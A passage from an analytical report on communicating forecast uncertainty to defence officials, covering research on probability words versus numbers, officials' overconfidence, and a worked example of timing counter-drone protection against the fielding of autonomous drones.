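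A forecaster's credibility also depends on what happens afterwards. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that when an event happened after forecasters had given it a low probability, they were more credible if they had used numbers rather than words. When the unlikely event did not happen, they were more credible if they had used words. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. Words also conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than numbers did, which is a drawback if the analyst is not supposed to recommend policy.

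### Overconfidence among officials

Officials adjust what they read to fit their own expectations, which are often too certain. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025, Texas National Security Review) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending four advanced military education programmes, and in most groups over 90 per cent took part. Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

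When officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 57 per cent of the time, and when they gave it 10 per cent, it was true 32 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50 per cent to everything. They could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. They were even more overconfident on questions about the future, though these may have been harder.

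Officials also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever a question proposed. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 such questions they came to 110. Someone asking for the chance that a weapon will arrive before 2030 should therefore also ask for the chance that it will arrive later or never. If the answers are 44 and 66 per cent, dividing each by 1.1 gives 40 and 60, which add up to 100.

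Before they began, a random group of officials spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. This improved their average Brier score to 0.274, against 0.291 for the others. The improvement closed about two-fifths of the gap to the score for always answering 50 per cent, but the group still did worse than that baseline. Greater caution accounted for 91 per cent of the improvement. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

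Survey answers are quick intuitions, and careful analysis may be better. Friedman cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes's study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the forecasts were underconfident. Moving every official forecast towards 50 per cent would have made these less accurate. The correction suits an untested personal hunch better than a pooled forecast from people with a good record.

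### A safeguard that will be ready at the end of 2029

Suppose a defence ministry is building protection for its bases against drones that jamming can't stop because they attack without a radio link. The protection will be ready at the end of 2029. The ministry mainly needs to know how likely a G-20 country is to field such drones before then.

The 2025 forecast gives a 25 per cent chance by 26 April 2029, followed by a yearly rate of 18 per cent. About 0.68 of a year remains until the end of 2029, so the chance that the weapons are still to come on that date is

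0.75 × (1 − 0.18)^0.68 = 0.66

The chance that they arrive first is therefore 34 per cent. It would have fallen to 28 per cent if nothing had counted as fielding by 5 December 2026 and there had been no other news.

A planner who compared only the median, May 2031, with the date the protection is ready, well over a year earlier, would wrongly conclude that the ministry had time to spare. A much narrower forecast with the same median, and a middle half of little more than a year, would give the weapons only about a 6 per cent chance of coming first. The risk under the wider forecast is nearly six times as high.

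The ministry's own date is uncertain too. If the project is equally likely to finish on time or two years late, the chance that the weapons come first rises to about 44 per cent, the average of 34 and 53.

#### The cost of acting early or late

Finishing a year sooner, at the end of 2028, would reduce the chance of being late from 34 to 23 per cent. If being late would cost a billion dollars however long the delay, the ministry should pay up to about 110 million dollars to finish a year sooner.

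Often the cost depends on how long the gap lasts. Let e be the cost of each year that the protection stands idle before the weapons exist, including upkeep and money that could have gone elsewhere. Let l be the cost of each year that the weapons exist and the protection does not. Let F be the chance that the weapons have arrived by the planned date. Postponing that date slightly saves e if they have not arrived, and costs l if they have. The best date is where the expected saving and cost are equal:

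e × (1 − F) = l × F, so F = e / (e + l)

| Cost of a year late, compared with a year early | Best date to be ready | Chance that the weapons come first |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | July 2037 | 75% |
| Equal | May 2031 | 50% |
| Three times | late April 2029 | 25% |
| Nine times | around the start of 2027 | 10% |

The median is the best target date only if finishing a year late is exactly as bad as finishing a year early. A target of the end of 2029 makes sense if finishing a year late is about twice as bad. The formula assumes that the loss grows in proportion to how early or late the ministry finishes, and that the ministry can choose any date. If the best date is too soon to meet, the ministry should finish as early as it can without spending more to speed up the work than the time saved is worth.

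### Objections to deciding from a range

Some intelligence professionals object that numerical probabilities suggest false precision. A 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate avoided them because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether numbers make officials more willing to take risks. The study showed 407 officials fictional decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue, with probabilities given in either words or percentages.

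In the main group of 208, percentages made no significant difference to support for acting. In a second group of 199, who saw only the hostage rescue, percentages reduced average support from 5.3 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Neither result fits the fear that percentages make people more reckless.

The objection applies more strongly to the people who produce the numbers. Participants who estimated probabilities themselves were more overconfident when they used percentages, especially the least accurate participants. That is a reason to take numbers from forecasters whose past forecasts have been scored, and to report "about one in three" instead of 34.5 per cent. Resistance to numbers can also fade with use. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put figures out of ten beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011, which its members disliked at first but got used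 to.

Officials ask for a single date because a contract or a budget needs one. They can have one if it is clearly labelled as a forecast or a decision. "An even chance by May 2031" is a forecast, while "be ready by April 2029" is a decision that also depends on costs. The forecast should keep its range. In another experiment, van der Bles and colleagues reported a fall in unemployment as "between 17,000 and 215,000", and readers' trust was about half a point out of seven lower than for a single figure. When the same range appeared beside the central estimate of 116,000, the loss of trust was small and not significant.

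The most serious objection is that a wide range gives officials an excuse to wait, and the hostage experiment partly supports it. In the second group, support for delaying the decision in order to gather more information rose from 3.1 to 4.1 when officials saw percentages. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that waiting is sometimes the wrong choice.

The best answer is to state the risk of waiting. If the protection takes three years to build, work must start by the end of 2026 to finish by the end of 2029. If work starts a year later, the chance that the weapons arrive first rises from 34 to 46 per cent. The delay may be worthwhile if the ministry expects to learn something during the year that could change its plan, but an eight-year disagreement among experts is not a sufficient reason to wait. When finishing late is worse than finishing early, a wider range around the same median usually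 calls for an earlier start.

### Ways of presenting a range

Cumulative probabilities suit readers with different deadlines, because each reader can look up the relevant year. For the 2025 forecast, they are:

| Fielded by the end of | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | 2035 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16% | 34% | 53% | 70% | 93% |

A graph of the same curve would also follow ODNI's advice to show relationships in time visually. The experiments on words and trust did not compare ways of presenting date ranges, so the argument for this format is that it directly answers a planner's question.

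A single pooled curve doesn't show whether experts are split into camps. For experts A and B from the first section, the pooled chance of 25 per cent by the start of 2030 is the average of A's 50 per cent and B's near zero. If the ministry must decide today and trusts both equally, it should still use 25 per cent. But if it sees the two figures separately, it can tell that finding out who is right could change the decision, and that it should ask both experts what evidence would persuade them.

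Officials can watch for that evidence if forecasts name specific signposts. ODNI asks analysts to identify indicators that would alter their judgements, and forecasters can attach a probability to each. For example, a forecaster might see a 40 per cent chance that the Pentagon's revised Directive 3000.09 will drop senior review of autonomous weapons. The forecaster might then put the chance of fielding by the end of 2029 at 43 per cent if the review is dropped and 28 per cent if it is kept. To be consistent, the current forecast must equal the weighted average of the two, which is 0.4 × 43 + 0.6 × 28, or 34 per cent.

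The ministry could then agree in advance to pay for faster work if the Pentagon drops the review. This helps only if the signpost appears early enough. If the ministry waits for the revised directive before starting, and it appears only in late 2027, a three-year project will not be ready until late 2030.
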